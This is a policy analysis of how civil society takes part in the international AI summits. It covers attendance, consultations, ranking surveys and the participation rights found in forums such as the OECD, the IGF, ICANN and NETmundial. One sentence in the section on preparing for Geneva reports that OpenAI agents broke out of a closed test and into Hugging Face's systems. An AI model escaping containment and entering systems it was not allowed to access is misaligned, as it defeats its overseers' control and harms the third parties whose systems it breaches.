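India opened its summit to anyone who registered. It also sought views early, holding online consultations in June 2025 on the summit's themes and intended outcomes. It then set up working groups and expert groups, and gave official status to events that outside organisations ran. The Deccan Chronicle's *Over 2.5 Lakh Register for AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that S. Krishnan, the senior official in the IT ministry, called the response overwhelming and said the organisers had never expected so many people.

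Estimates of attendance at the 2026 summit in India are uncertain. NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, from the Indian government's digital services division, reports about 600,000 in-person attendees. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the exhibition had more than 500,000 visitors, according to News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026). *Scaling the summit* (2026), in the university magazine Shaastra, gives a similar figure for "footfalls", which suggests that someone who came on three days was counted three times. Just over 300,000 people had registered when the organisers paused registration, so the number of individuals was probably much lower than 600,000.

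Most of these visitors could not enter on 19 February, the most important day. Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21; Here's Why* reported that the organisers closed the site to the public for restricted sessions. Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke that day to heads of state and company executives. The Global Network Initiative writes that civil society was not permitted to attend.

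The closure applied to the general public and may have had ordinary reasons, such as security for so many leaders, but the chief executives of the large AI companies got in. According to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, pointed to this contrast at the summit. She also praised India for holding the first AI summit that did not require an invitation. She made both points on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had scheduled for the last session of the last day in a distant room.

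The programme favoured governments and companies. Apar Gupta founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group that analysed the summit's agenda. Gupta (2026), *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, reports that government bodies helped organise about 40% of the 793 public events, and that multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35%. Trade unionists and human rights defenders had no equivalent of the executives' roundtable or the leaders' plenary. In what he calls a rough keyword search, Gupta found that words such as "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of high-level sessions.

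Gupta is a critic of the Indian government, and he counted who organised the sessions, not who spoke at them. His figures also imply that everyone else organised roughly 200 events, about twice the total number of side events in Paris. Civil society therefore had far more space in New Delhi than at any earlier summit, but it had no place in the few sessions that leaders attended.

Some officials came to civil society's own events. On 17 February, the Global Network Initiative and a research centre at National Law University Delhi held a meeting for more than 400 people. The Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities* lists 144 people from civil society and 46 from governments in a breakdown of 360 participants. This is the best evidence that anyone in government heard these organisations during the summit week, although an official in the audience may have no say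 over a declaration.

### Barriers that an invitation does not remove

An invited organisation may still be unable to afford to attend. Gupta reported hotel rooms in New Delhi at up to $6,000 a night. The Global Network Initiative and its partner paid for the travel of about four dozen experts, mostly from Africa, Asia and Latin America (their summary variously gives the number as "four dozen", 52 and more than 50). For comparison, about 300 people attended the two organisations' forum for academics and civil society on 16 February.

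Google, Amazon and charitable foundations were among the sponsors of the meeting on 17 February. The participants were not accountable to the sponsors, but a watchdog's independence would still be safer if its travel money came from a host government, a foundation or several sources at once.

A summit's date can also exclude people. Nelson pointed out that the New Delhi summit coincided with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Only about 5% of the participants at the 17 February meeting came from East and Southeast Asia, compared with 22% from North America, which is much farther away. Lunar New Year may be part of the reason. A host that checks the calendar early enough can change the date at no cost, but the Indian organisers could do little about hotel prices once several hundred thousand people had decided to come.

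Alanoca and Okolo expect visas and prices to be the main obstacles in Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities. An applicant from Lagos or Dhaka may need a consulate appointment, bank statements and several weeks of waiting, and may still be refused. The people who send the invitations do not usually issue the visas, but hosts can reduce the risk by naming participants early enough to allow for visa processing and asking their own consulates to prioritize those applications.

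Language matters most during preparation, because the text is usually almost finished by the time the summit begins. A group that has to translate a draft before its members can discuss it has less time to reply than one that works in English, and interpreters at the summit do not solve this. The six Korean organisations issued their protest in both Korean and English, because a statement in Korean alone would have reached few of the visiting delegations.

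Arnstein described similar obstacles in American cities. In Providence, some elected residents attended three to five meetings a week and had nobody to explain the official's figures to them. She concluded that residents' influence on advisory boards depended largely on the quality of their technical help and on how well their community had organised. Travel grants pay for neither technical help nor organising, but the seven preparatory events that the Global Network Initiative held before the New Delhi summit may have helped with both.

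### Tracing a commitment to civil society

Arnstein also recorded a case in which consultation worked. Planners in Denver wanted to teach poor residents how to shop, because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that these shopkeepers also gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions.

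The case is convincing because the programme's director described what the planners first intended, what the residents told them and what changed as a result. A summit commitment can resemble an earlier request without resulting from it, so showing influence would require similar evidence: a draft without the commitment, a dated proposal specific enough to recognise, and a later draft that includes the commitment. There should also be some reason to think that the governments would not have made the change anyway, ideally an account from someone who did the drafting.

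One such resemblance is the international review of the science agreed at Bletchley. In a summary dated 31 October 2023, the UK government reported that participants at its preparatory events shared a wish for clearer evidence about AI risks. It also mentioned the "significant benefit" of a single assessment of the evidence and suggested that Britain could lead the work. Two days later, the countries at the summit agreed to support exactly that. But companies as well as academics and charities had attended the events, and the summary does not identify who made the suggestion. If officials already planned such a review, they would also have had good reason to record support for it.

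The open letter's effect is just as uncertain. The Chair's summary records that participants wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy as future ones, which was one of the letter's main demands. However, on 16 October, two weeks before the letter appeared, the UK government had published a programme that included a roundtable on bias and inequality, so the letter cannot have prompted the roundtable, though earlier criticism may have.

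At the time of the Seoul summit, Britain announced £8.5 million for research on protecting society from AI's risks, including its wider effects on institutions. Cantwell-Corn welcomed this as a first commitment to study systemic risks. The grants matched what he and other critics had asked for, but neither he nor the government has shown that the criticism led to them.

The Global Network Initiative makes a more direct claim about New Delhi, where its members contributed to two of the expert groups. It writes that they helped shape companies' voluntary commitments to improve AI in more languages. Contributing to an official group is better evidence of influence than sending a letter. But according to Sinha (2026), in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, the Indian government itself wanted such commitments and was asking large technology companies for them. The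 Initiative may have improved the wording or detail of commitments that companies would have made anyway.

Its claim to have changed the summit's procedure is stronger. It lobbied Indian officials for almost a year to make room for civil society, and the government then gave official status to four of its preparatory events and to its meeting in New Delhi. It influenced access to the summit, but not what governments promised.

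The clearest case of civil society sharing in a decision came from Paris, where charitable foundations joined governments and private investors to launch Current AI, the programme for AI in the public interest. Creative Commons also mentions ROOST, a project to build free online safety tools, which grew out of a conversation at an earlier summit. Foundations can help decide what such programmes do because they pay for them. Most unions and rights groups have no comparable funds. Neither project obliges a government or an AI company to act on its own models.

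Some organisations doubt that attending is worth the effort. In an essay written a month before the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute asked whether the summits distract campaigners from national and local disputes, where they have more power. Arnstein similarly worried that participation without power lets officials claim to have considered every side. The Institute still saw some value in the summits, because the focus on extreme risks at Bletchley had provoked a wide public debate about existing harms. Campaigners can join that debate without attending a summit, but the summit gives them an occasion and an audience.

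## Public consultation before a summit

In a public consultation, organisers publish a question or a draft and invite anyone interested to respond. Before a summit, this lets them hear from people who will not attend, but only from those who learn of the consultation and choose to reply.

An opinion survey puts the same questions to a sample that resembles the population, so it can estimate how many people hold each view. Deliberation gives a smaller group, often drawn by lot, time to hear evidence and discuss it before answering. For a proposal to label AI-generated images, for example, a survey would estimate how many people want labels. A consultation might bring in a photographer who explains that labels disappear when people copy a picture, and a deliberating group would show whether its members still want labels after hearing this.

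Consulting people also creates an obligation to report back. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) uses a five-level scale from the International Association for Public Participation. "Consult" is the second level, above informing people. An organiser at this level asks for feedback on an analysis, a set of options or a decision, and promises to explain how the feedback influenced the result.

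Aaronson and Moreno found that three governments did not meet this standard when they consulted on AI policy. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, of which only three came from civil society organisations. None of the three governments set up a feedback loop with the people who replied. Aaronson and Moreno also object that less than 1% of each population took part. This is a weaker complaint, because a single well-informed reply can expose a mistake in a draft.

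### The consultation for Paris

Before the 2025 Paris summit, five French and international organisations ran two consultations, one for the public and one for experts. Make.org, a French company that runs online consultations, hosted the public one from mid-September to 4 November 2024. It asked, "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?"

Participants could submit a proposal of their own or vote on other people's by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". In all, 11,661 people took part and cast 121,325 votes. According to Make.org's report *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), they submitted 575 proposals, of which 502 passed validation. (The consultation's website gives 649 proposals without explaining the difference.)

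Make.org then sorted the proposals by their votes. A proposal entered the "consensus zone" if more than 60% of its votes were in favour. It entered the "controversy zone" if fewer than 60% were in favour and more than 15% were against. The analysts set aside proposals with more than 60% of votes against or more than 40% neutral, along with those close to the edge of a zone. They grouped similar proposals among the rest into 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones.

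The most popular idea, with 86% agreement, was to monitor the expansion of AI and better define its role in society. Harmonising ethics and global governance came next, with 85%. The largest group of proposals, 56, concerned using AI to simplify administrative procedures, but voters were divided on this. They were also divided on whether to stop using AI. One proposal to stop is part of a "controversial idea" in the report, although 49% were in favour and 39% against.

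These percentages are less precise than they look. The average participant cast about ten votes and so judged about 2% of the proposals, and the average proposal received about 240 votes. Even in a random sample of that size, chance alone can move a result by about six percentage points either way. A proposal with 63% support and one with 58% might therefore be equally popular.

Grouping the proposals makes the results harder to interpret. The idea of harmonising global governance combines a global or European ethics committee, technical standards, and regular reports on AI like those the UN's climate panel produces. Someone who voted for the committee may have had no opinion on the reports, so the 85% does not measure support for either one alone.

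The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, led the separate expert consultation. It asked more than 200 people from universities, non-profits, trade unions and scientific organisations on five continents for more detailed views on how governments could put proposals into practice. The organisers combined the two sets of results into five priorities: global governance, shared safety standards, education, environmental sustainability and AI in the public interest.

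Some recommendations under these headings are quite specific, such as a report card on whether AI companies keep their commitments. The report card is not among the 15 popular ideas, so it probably came from the experts. Combining the results made the experts' recommendations seem backed by more than 10,000 citizens, most of whom had never voted on them.

### Who the citizens were

Make.org's online results for *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* compare voters' ages with those of the general population, using population figures from INSEE, the French statistics office.

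| Age | Share of votes | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 11% | 13% |
| 25–34 | 10% | 14% |
| 35–44 | 8% | 15% |
| 45–54 | 16% | 16% |
| 55–64 | 24% | 16% |
| 65 and over | 29% | 26% |

People aged 55 and over made up 42% of the population but cast 53% of the votes, while those aged 25 to 44 made up 29% and cast 18%. Per person, the older group cast about twice as many votes as the younger one, which includes many people starting their careers and many parents of small children.

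This imbalance could change a close result. Suppose 70% of people aged 55 and over favour a proposal, and 50% of younger people do. Support would be about 58% in the whole population (0.42 × 70 + 0.58 × 50), but about 61% with the consultation's mix of voters, which would put the proposal in the consensus zone.

The age imbalance among voters could not have produced the 86% agreement with monitoring AI. Even if every voter aged 55 or over had agreed with the idea, adjusting the two age groups to their true sizes would lower the figure only to about 83%.

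The larger problem is that participants chose themselves. Analysts could correct for age by giving more weight to younger people's votes, but that would not correct for participants' unusual interest in the subject. Quotas in selection by lot have the same limitation.

The comparison with France also has little relevance to a global summit. The Future Society described the citizens and experts as coming from around the world, but matching the French age distribution would not make the voters representative of Kenyans or Brazilians. The results support the claim that most people who voted on these proposals agreed with them, but not claims about what "citizens" want, in France or anywhere else.

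### Did the summit follow the recommendations?

After the summit, The Future Society reportedly found that about 55% of the recommendations had been implemented. It had led one of the two consultations, so it was judging the success of its own work.

A percentage like this depends heavily on how the assessor counts. For example, the environmental recommendations included mandatory efficiency standards and a public ranking of AI models by sustainability. An energy leaderboard was launched at the summit, but the closing statement did not make any standard mandatory. An assessor could count this as one success out of two, as a single recommendation half fulfilled, or as a failure if the purpose was to oblige companies to use less energy. Vague recommendations are also easier to fulfil than specific ones, so recommending "new mechanisms" can lead to a higher score than recommending a vote.

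Even a perfect match between a consultation proposal and a summit outcome would not prove that the consultation influenced the summit. For example, participants in the public consultation proposed regular reports on AI modelled on those of the UN climate panel, and the International AI Safety Report fits that description. But techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* mentions that the report's interim version came out in May 2024, which was four months before the consultation opened.

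The consultations' influence on Current AI, the programme for AI in the public interest, is less certain. The programme matches the call for public-interest projects, and it started with $400 million from the French government, foundations and companies including Google and Salesforce. The organisers of the consultations presented their results on 9 December 2024, two months before the summit. Backers like these had probably begun negotiating before then, though the results may have helped the French government defend the plan.

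The organisers had promised to submit the results to the summit's working groups, so any influence should be visible in changes to those groups' drafts.

### A ranking by 44 organisations

The consultations also led to a smaller exercise in which participants had to rank competing demands. On 11 February 2025, 61 people at an official side event in Paris discussed the results and proposed ways to fill gaps in AI governance. The organisers condensed the proposals into 15 priorities, then ten. Between 15 and 25 February, 44 research institutes, think tanks and advocacy groups ranked the ten in an online survey. In *10 AI Governance Priorities*, Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues (2025) gave ten points to an organisation's first choice, nine to its second and so on, then averaged the points for each priority.

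| Priority | Average score |
|---|---|
| Legally binding "red lines" for certain high-risk or uncontrollable systems | 7.25 |
| Independent audits and checks on safety commitments, with penalties | 6.52 |
| Plans for managing AI crises | 5.98 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5.27 |
| A strong role for civil society in AI governance | 4.73 |
| Support for the network of AI safety institutes | 4.36 |
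| Regular independent scientific reports | 4.21 |
| "AI for Good" projects in fields such as health and climate | 3.77 |
| Sustainability, equity and labour protections | 3.57 |
| Regular high-level AI summits | 3.16 |

These organisations cared more about what governments require of AI companies than about their own place in the process. A role for civil society came fifth, and further summits came last. The ranking is useful to a host because almost any of the ten would probably have won broad agreement in a consultation like Make.org's, where voters don't have to choose between proposals.

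A high published average can reflect either consensus or a serious split, though Jeanmaire and colleagues treat it as a sign of consensus. Red lines would average 7.25 if 11 organisations ranked them third and the other 33 ranked them fourth, and 7.3 if 31 ranked them first and 13 ranked them last.

The averages add up to 48.8, but they would add up to 55 if every organisation had ranked all ten items, so some organisations must have left items out. A low score can therefore mean that organisations ranked an item near the bottom or did not rank it at all.

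Jeanmaire and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is modest and cannot represent all of civil society. The respondents were anonymous, described their own organisations, and heard of the survey through the organisers' networks and professional contacts. The options they ranked had been proposed by people who were able to get to Paris, so a domestic workers' union that wanted something else could only have ranked other people's demands.

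### A citizens' panel alongside Bletchley

Deliberation involves far fewer people than the Paris consultation did, and takes far more of their time. Connected by Data, one of the groups behind the open letter before the Bletchley summit, held a People's Panel on AI during the week of the summit, with 11 members of the public recruited by lottery. For several days they followed the AI Fringe, a programme of public events around the summit. They also questioned experts and discussed what they had heard, then agreed on recommendations, including a greater say for citizens in how AI is governed.

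Eleven people are too few to estimate what a population thinks, and a different draw might have produced different recommendations. But unlike voters on Make.org's website, the members had to listen to each other and to people who knew the subject. They could also explain and qualify their recommendations, whereas a vote records only agreement or disagreement.

The panel could not influence the Bletchley Declaration because it presented its recommendations at the end of the week, after governments had agreed on the text. A panel meant to affect a declaration would have to finish months earlier, and officials would have to commit in advance to responding to its recommendations.

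Tim Davies, who worked on the panel, has since looked for ways to do this internationally. His *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* presents several options, including a global citizens' assembly, which he developed from interviews and workshops in mid-2024. In 2026 he and others proposed a permanent "citizens' track" to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* describes how the track would connect local deliberations with international meetings. Local groups could meet in their own languages without needing visas, but whoever combined their conclusions would have considerable influence over what diplomats read.

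### Preparing for Geneva

Consultation on the 2027 summit began more than a year ahead. On 1 April 2026, the conference GenAI Zürich and the ICT4Peace Foundation, a Swiss organisation concerned with technology and peace, held a roundtable for 42 invited participants. Thomas Schneider of BAKOM, the federal communications office, and Markus Reubi of the foreign ministry moderated it with the foundation's founder. The hosts also invited written submissions online and had received 55 by the time they reported, 52 of them with substantive answers.

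GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarises both for a meeting of a government forum in Bern on 13 April. Contributors wanted practical tools instead of another declaration. Their priorities included trusted digital infrastructure, AI literacy, human rights and help for smaller states. They also wanted openness about how the organisers set the agenda, choose participants and use what people tell them.

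The summary's lists of names show that at least nine people, including employees of Amazon's cloud business and the chipmaker Nvidia, contributed to both the roundtable and the written submissions. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence of broad support than the summary repeatedly suggests. Neither list includes a trade union or a consumer organisation. Many contributors worked for technology companies, start-ups or technical universities, which may help explain why the recommendations include more certified computing capacity and incentives for investors in Swiss AI.

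A different group produced different priorities at an online workshop five weeks later, on 6 May. BAKOM co-hosted the workshop with the Global Network Initiative and its partner at National Law University Delhi. It had been planned as a private meeting in Zambia at RightsCon, a digital rights conference. More than 65 people took part, divided into groups for Africa, Latin America, Asia, Europe and North America.

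Human rights came up first in every regional group, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). African participants wanted protection against companies extracting data from communities without consent. Latin American participants wanted companies to investigate how their products affect human rights. The most consistent practical request was for travel funding and help getting visas. In the April submissions, some respondents also proposed compensation and help with visas.

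The difference shows why a host should consult several groups and keep their answers separate, although neither event was a survey and so it does not show which priorities are more widespread. The UN did this to some extent before its Global Dialogue in July 2026, for which it received more than 1,500 written submissions. Its press release, EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), reports a disagreement that a single combined ranking would have hidden: governments were the only group to put building countries' capacities first, while most other groups put safety first.

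In May, Swiss officials said the summit's format, date and scope were still open. At the public launch in Geneva in July, the minister Albert Rösti announced the date and two priorities, prosperity and trustworthy use, as NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reported. The priorities are broad enough to cover almost everything the two groups had requested, so they don't show which requests the government had accepted. That same week, Rösti called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

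Some of the April input already looks dated. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace did not make extreme risks a priority in the recommendations they drew from it. By the autumn, ICT4Peace's founder, Daniel Stauffacher, was writing and speaking almost entirely about those risks in connection with Geneva. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit* lists his September newspaper article on the subject and a speech he gave in China on 4 November. In another article, he pointed to OpenAI's agents, which had broken out of a closed test that summer and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A host that consults only once, 14 months before a summit, will miss changes of this kind. The Swiss government has a chance to consult again at the "Road to Geneva" events.

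### Publishing what happened to each suggestion

Participants in both Swiss consultations asked for transparency about how their input feeds into decisions. The North American group in the May workshop also asked whether Switzerland could give civil society a formal part in setting the agenda. The government could grant the first request without the second, because it can explain how it used the input and still set the agenda itself.

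Officials would first have to publish the submissions, leaving out names where contributors want confidentiality. Australia published 447 of the 510 it received. Officials would then split each submission into separate requests, because one letter might contain requests for travel grants, a session on surveillance and a ban on autonomous weapons. Each request would get a number, an official responsible for it and a reply stating whether it was accepted, accepted in part, rejected or passed to another body. The reply would give a reason and, for an accepted request, cite the line in the programme or draft that had changed.

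A reply to the request for travel money might read: "Accepted in part. The summit will pay for 40 participants from low-income countries; it cannot pay for everyone invited." This would be more useful than "We value the contribution of civil society" because applicants would know what the summit would fund and could look for other money.

Answering every request is manageable for a summit of Geneva's size. If each of the 52 substantive submissions contained five requests, officials would have 260 to answer, and many would overlap. At the same rate, the UN's 1,500 submissions would contain 7,500 requests, so officials would have to group similar ones and answer each group once. They should let contributors check the grouping, since a specific demand can easily be lost under a general heading, as the proposal for regular reports was in the Paris consultation.

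Diplomacy limits what a host can explain. If Switzerland proposes a passage on surveillance and another government has it removed, Swiss officials may not be free to say who objected. They can still publish their own proposals, which would show whether a request reached the negotiations.

Officials could also claim that a suggestion had prompted something they already planned, though dated drafts would make that harder. The May participants wanted a similar public record for the summit's promises, with a named owner and a deadline for each, reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. The two records could share a format, so that readers could trace a request from submission to commitment and see whether anyone kept the commitment.

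The timing of officials' replies to submissions matters more than their format. If the replies appear after the summit, contributors learn why their proposals were rejected but can do nothing about it. For Geneva, officials would need to publish their first replies by early 2027, while the working groups are still drafting and contributors have time to challenge a poor reason.

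## Observer status, speaking rights and votes in other forums

Once a consultation closes, an organisation that wants to read the next draft, answer an objection or challenge a refusal needs a right to take part in the meetings. Other technology forums have granted such rights for decades, though the terms vary widely.

### What a forum can grant

The simplest right is to attend, which lets a watchdog report what ministers said. The right to see drafts is often more useful, because an organisation that has the text can object to it without attending, but hears only speeches if it attends without the text. An organisation may also submit papers, though no one is obliged to read them. The right to speak is most useful before the text is settled.

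If an organisation can propose text, it can give negotiators specific words to accept or reject. A seat on the body that sets the agenda lets it influence which subjects come up and who speaks on them. The strongest right is a vote or, where a forum works by consensus, the power to block decisions.

Observer status usually includes attendance, papers and some speaking time, but no vote. How secure these rights are depends largely on whether and where they are written down. A chair can end a custom at short notice, but changing a treaty, bylaws or a council decision takes a formal procedure that others can see and contest.

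### Advisory bodies at the OECD

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, has the oldest of these arrangements. According to the OECD, business and trade unions have had institutional status there since 1962 through two advisory bodies, BIAC for business and TUAC for unions. The status of business is based on an OECD Council decision from that year. The Council and the Secretary-General consult both bodies annually, and most committees deal with them regularly.

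Civil society got a comparable body 46 years later, and it covers only digital policy. According to the digital rights group EFF, the OECD committee responsible for internet policy accepted a proposal in December 2008 to create the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC). CSISAC has no vote, but its statement to ministers (CSISAC 2022) describes most of the other rights as normal practice: it receives documents in advance, comments on them and joins the discussion at meetings. In 2017 the OECD also invited CSISAC to join the steering group of a project that connected more than 70 pieces of digital work in 14 committees, a role close to a seat on an agenda-setting body.

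A 2011 dispute at the OECD showed the extent of these rights. Civil society took part in the negotiations over principles for internet policy for two weeks. CSISAC (2011) called the discussions productive, and on 28 June the governments, companies and technical experts agreed to reopen the draft. The next day, CSISAC (2011) declined to endorse the result. It objected that the text mentioned intellectual property seven times and fair use not at all, and that it might push internet providers into judging which content was lawful.

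The OECD published the principles anyway. Marzouki (2011), in *CSISAC Press Release on OECD Communique on Internet Policy-Making Principles*, reported that its member governments, Egypt, and the business and technical advisory bodies endorsed them. Intellectual Property Watch's *OECD holds ground on strong IP internet policy principles* (2011) described the OECD as fending off attempts to soften the text. Civil society had obtained a further round of negotiation, but none of these accounts identifies a passage that changed because of it. Civil society's refusal to endorse the principles meant that the OECD could not present them as the shared position of all its advisory bodies.

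In 2022 governments set aside the usual practice while the OECD was preparing a declaration on how governments obtain data held by companies, a subject that involves intelligence agencies. CSISAC attended one meeting in 2021 but was then excluded from the talks, apart from one briefing. It saw a draft, but did not see the final text until it was published. CSISAC accepted that such negotiations are sensitive, but argued that there was no reason to exclude it once governments had agreed. It asked the OECD for a written procedure for sensitive subjects. Talks on frontier AI could exclude civil society in the same way, since some of the risks they cover also affect national security.

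Civil society groups have firmer rights to be heard on the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The *Decision of the Council on the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises* (2025) states that the Investment Committee "shall periodically invite" the views of business, the unions and OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations. These bodies can also request a discussion, and the committee must take account of their views, "as appropriate", when it reports to the Council.

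OECD Watch can also trigger a review of how a government has handled a complaint against a company. Each participating government runs an office for these complaints, and in November 2017 OECD Watch filed the first formal challenge to an office's handling of a case, which concerned Australia's. The Investment Committee and its working party examined the challenge. OECD Watch's *Recommendations to strengthen the substantiated submission process* credits them with rigour but criticises several of the review's procedures. A right to demand a review may be more useful to a watchdog than speaking time, because it obliges governments to look at a particular failure. The AI summits have no equivalent procedure for broken commitments.

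### The Internet Governance Forum's agenda group

The Internet Governance Forum is an annual UN meeting on internet policy that began in 2006. Its mandate comes from a UN summit in Tunis in 2005, and the General Assembly made the forum permanent in December 2025. Anyone can attend and speak. The forum adopts no treaties or binding decisions, so participants have nothing to vote on.

Non-governmental groups do have power over the programme through a Multistakeholder Advisory Group, which chooses the themes and assesses proposals for sessions. It has about 40 members from governments, companies, civil society and the technical community. Each community nominates candidates, and the UN Secretary-General appoints the members and replaces about a third of them every year. A digital rights group from Kenya can therefore help decide whether surveillance gets a main session, whereas no organisation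 outside government could help choose the sessions at Bletchley.

Between the forum's annual meetings, volunteers run groups on particular subjects, including a policy network on AI, and more than 150 countries and regions hold their own forums. People who cannot afford to attend the annual meeting can join these groups online or go to a forum closer to home.

The effect on the programme is easy to verify because the proposals and the final schedule are public. The effect on policy is much harder to trace, because a government may change a law after its officials hear an argument at the forum without any text recording the connection. Ministers and chief executives also have less reason to come because the forum makes no decisions. An agenda group's choices would matter more at an AI summit, where leaders already attend and the meeting ends in a declaration.

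### Votes at ICANN

Non-governmental groups hold formal power at the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. ICANN's bylaws set out who votes on what.

ICANN's policy for general domains such as .com starts in a council with two houses. One has seven votes and represents the companies that run and sell domain names. In the other, commercial users have six votes, non-commercial users have six and an independent appointee has one. A recommendation gets a "supermajority" if two thirds of each house support it, or if three quarters of one house and more than half of the other do. ICANN's board can then reject it only if more than two thirds of directors find it against the interests of ICANN or its community.

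The six non-commercial members can make a proposal much harder to pass by voting together. If they all oppose it and everyone else in their house supports it, it gets seven of 13 votes, which is more than half but less than two thirds. The proposal then needs three quarters of the other house, which means six of its seven votes. If the independent appointee also votes against it, support falls to six of 13 and no supermajority is possible.

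Governments have less formal power here than in any other forum in this comparison. They sit on an advisory committee, and the board can reject even their unanimous advice with a 60% vote. The board must then look for a solution that both sides can accept.

In 2016, when the United States gave up its oversight of ICANN, new bylaws let the organisation's constituent bodies jointly reject its budget and remove its directors. The bylaws also committed ICANN to respecting human rights. Non-commercial participants had pressed for that commitment as full members of the working group that drafted the reforms, which is good evidence that their part in the drafting changed the outcome.

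ICANN's best-known reversal is weaker evidence for the value of votes. In April 2020 the board refused to approve the sale of the organisation that runs .org addresses, which many charities use, to a private equity firm for about $1.1 billion. Non-profits around the world had protested, and California's attorney general, who has authority over the state's charities, had urged the board to refuse. Public pressure and the attorney general's opposition probably influenced the board more than any council seat did.

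ICANN can share power without a treaty because it controls access to domains, which companies need. A firm that wants to run a domain must sign a contract and accept the policies that come with it. Fees on domain names pay for ICANN's staff and meetings. At a meeting in Geneva on 8 July 2026, some participants asked whether a similar body could exist for the technical protocols of AI, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026). An AI summit has no comparable resource to withhold, so a developer that ignores a declaration can still release its model.

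### Open drafting at NETmundial

NETmundial was a two-day meeting on internet governance that Brazil hosted in São Paulo in April 2014, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. Like the AI summits, it was not based on a treaty and its host set the rules, but it let everyone work on the text of its final statement, which the AI summits have not done.

The organisers collected 188 written contributions by early March. Committees that included civil society, companies, academics and governments turned them into a draft, which the organisers published on 14 April, nine days before the meeting. Readers left more than 1,000 comments on individual paragraphs. In São Paulo, governments, companies, civil society and the technical and academic community each had a microphone, and the chairs took speakers from the four queues in turn. Drafting groups from all the communities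 then revised the text while other participants watched.

The meeting adopted its statement by "rough consensus", which meant that the chairs could proceed although some participants still objected. Russia, Cuba and India expressed reservations, but none could block the text. Many civil society groups were disappointed too. They wanted stronger language against mass surveillance and a commitment to net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The statement left net neutrality for later discussion. It did mention the rights of authors and creators, as companies that own copyrights had wanted.

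Civil society had the right to propose text and shared in the decision, but still lost some of its main demands. The organisers published the contributions and drafts, so anyone can check which proposals survived. This is not possible for any AI summit declaration. The statement was not binding, which made it easier for governments to accept such a procedure.

NETmundial had no permanent organisation of its own and relied on Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, a standing body of officials, companies, academics and civil society, to help organise it. The committee's executive arm has staff and an income from .br domain names. A host without such a body would have to build one or find a partner.

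A second meeting in 2024 produced the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines. Organisers who follow them should take account of power differences between participants, publish how they reach decisions, and explain how they used each contribution. The guidelines also describe the stages of a process, from defining the issue to checking whether anyone carried out the result. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript from July 2026, one panellist recommends them for every new AI governance process. An adviser from the Swiss foreign ministry also cited them the next day when he described preparations for the 2027 summit. He linked them to human rights but did not promise open drafting.

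### Speaking without a vote on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, states have held discussions under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Under the rules of procedure, non-governmental organisations may attend public meetings, and by custom the chair lets them speak, generally after states. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes part as an authority on the laws of war. Only states make decisions, and they do so by consensus.

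Campaigners helped to put autonomous weapons on the agenda. Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban in November 2012, a coalition called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started work in April 2013, and states agreed in November 2013 to hold talks. A UN expert had also called for action in the meantime, so the agreement was not due to the campaign alone, but few governments had shown any interest before the campaign began.

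The Red Cross has influenced the content of talks on autonomous weapons. In 2021 it proposed banning those that target people or have effects nobody can predict, and restricting the rest. Many states now favour a similar division, and the chair's drafts have followed it. Some governments arrived at this division independently, and they disagree about what belongs in each category.

By the end of 2025 the talks on autonomous weapons had produced eleven non-binding principles and no treaty. Russia and a few other military powers opposed new binding rules and could block them because the talks required consensus. Giving campaigners a vote would not have helped, because most states already supported negotiations and could not overcome the objections. Supporters therefore also took the matter to the UN General Assembly, which can vote by majority, and in December 2023 it adopted a resolution on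 the subject by 152 votes to four. The resolution kept autonomous weapons under discussion in a second forum but placed no obligation on the states that opposed it.

### The rules of the UN Global Dialogue

Of these forums, the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is closest in subject to the AI summits. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created it as a platform for governments and "all relevant stakeholders". It meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, and does not cover military uses of AI.

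The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developing and one from a developed country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary. Outsiders can submit views and speak, but the resolution gives them no seat on an agenda body and no right to propose text.

Governments weakened one provision during the negotiations. In July 2025, the United Nations (2025) circulated a draft that provided for a declaration "open to the endorsement of all relevant stakeholders". Under the resolution adopted in August, the co-chairs of the 2027 session will instead hold intergovernmental consultations on "common understandings", taking other contributions into account. Outsiders lost only the chance to endorse a finished text. The consultations matter more, because they will feed into a UN review of digital policy and may be the only part of the process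 in which governments have to agree on anything.

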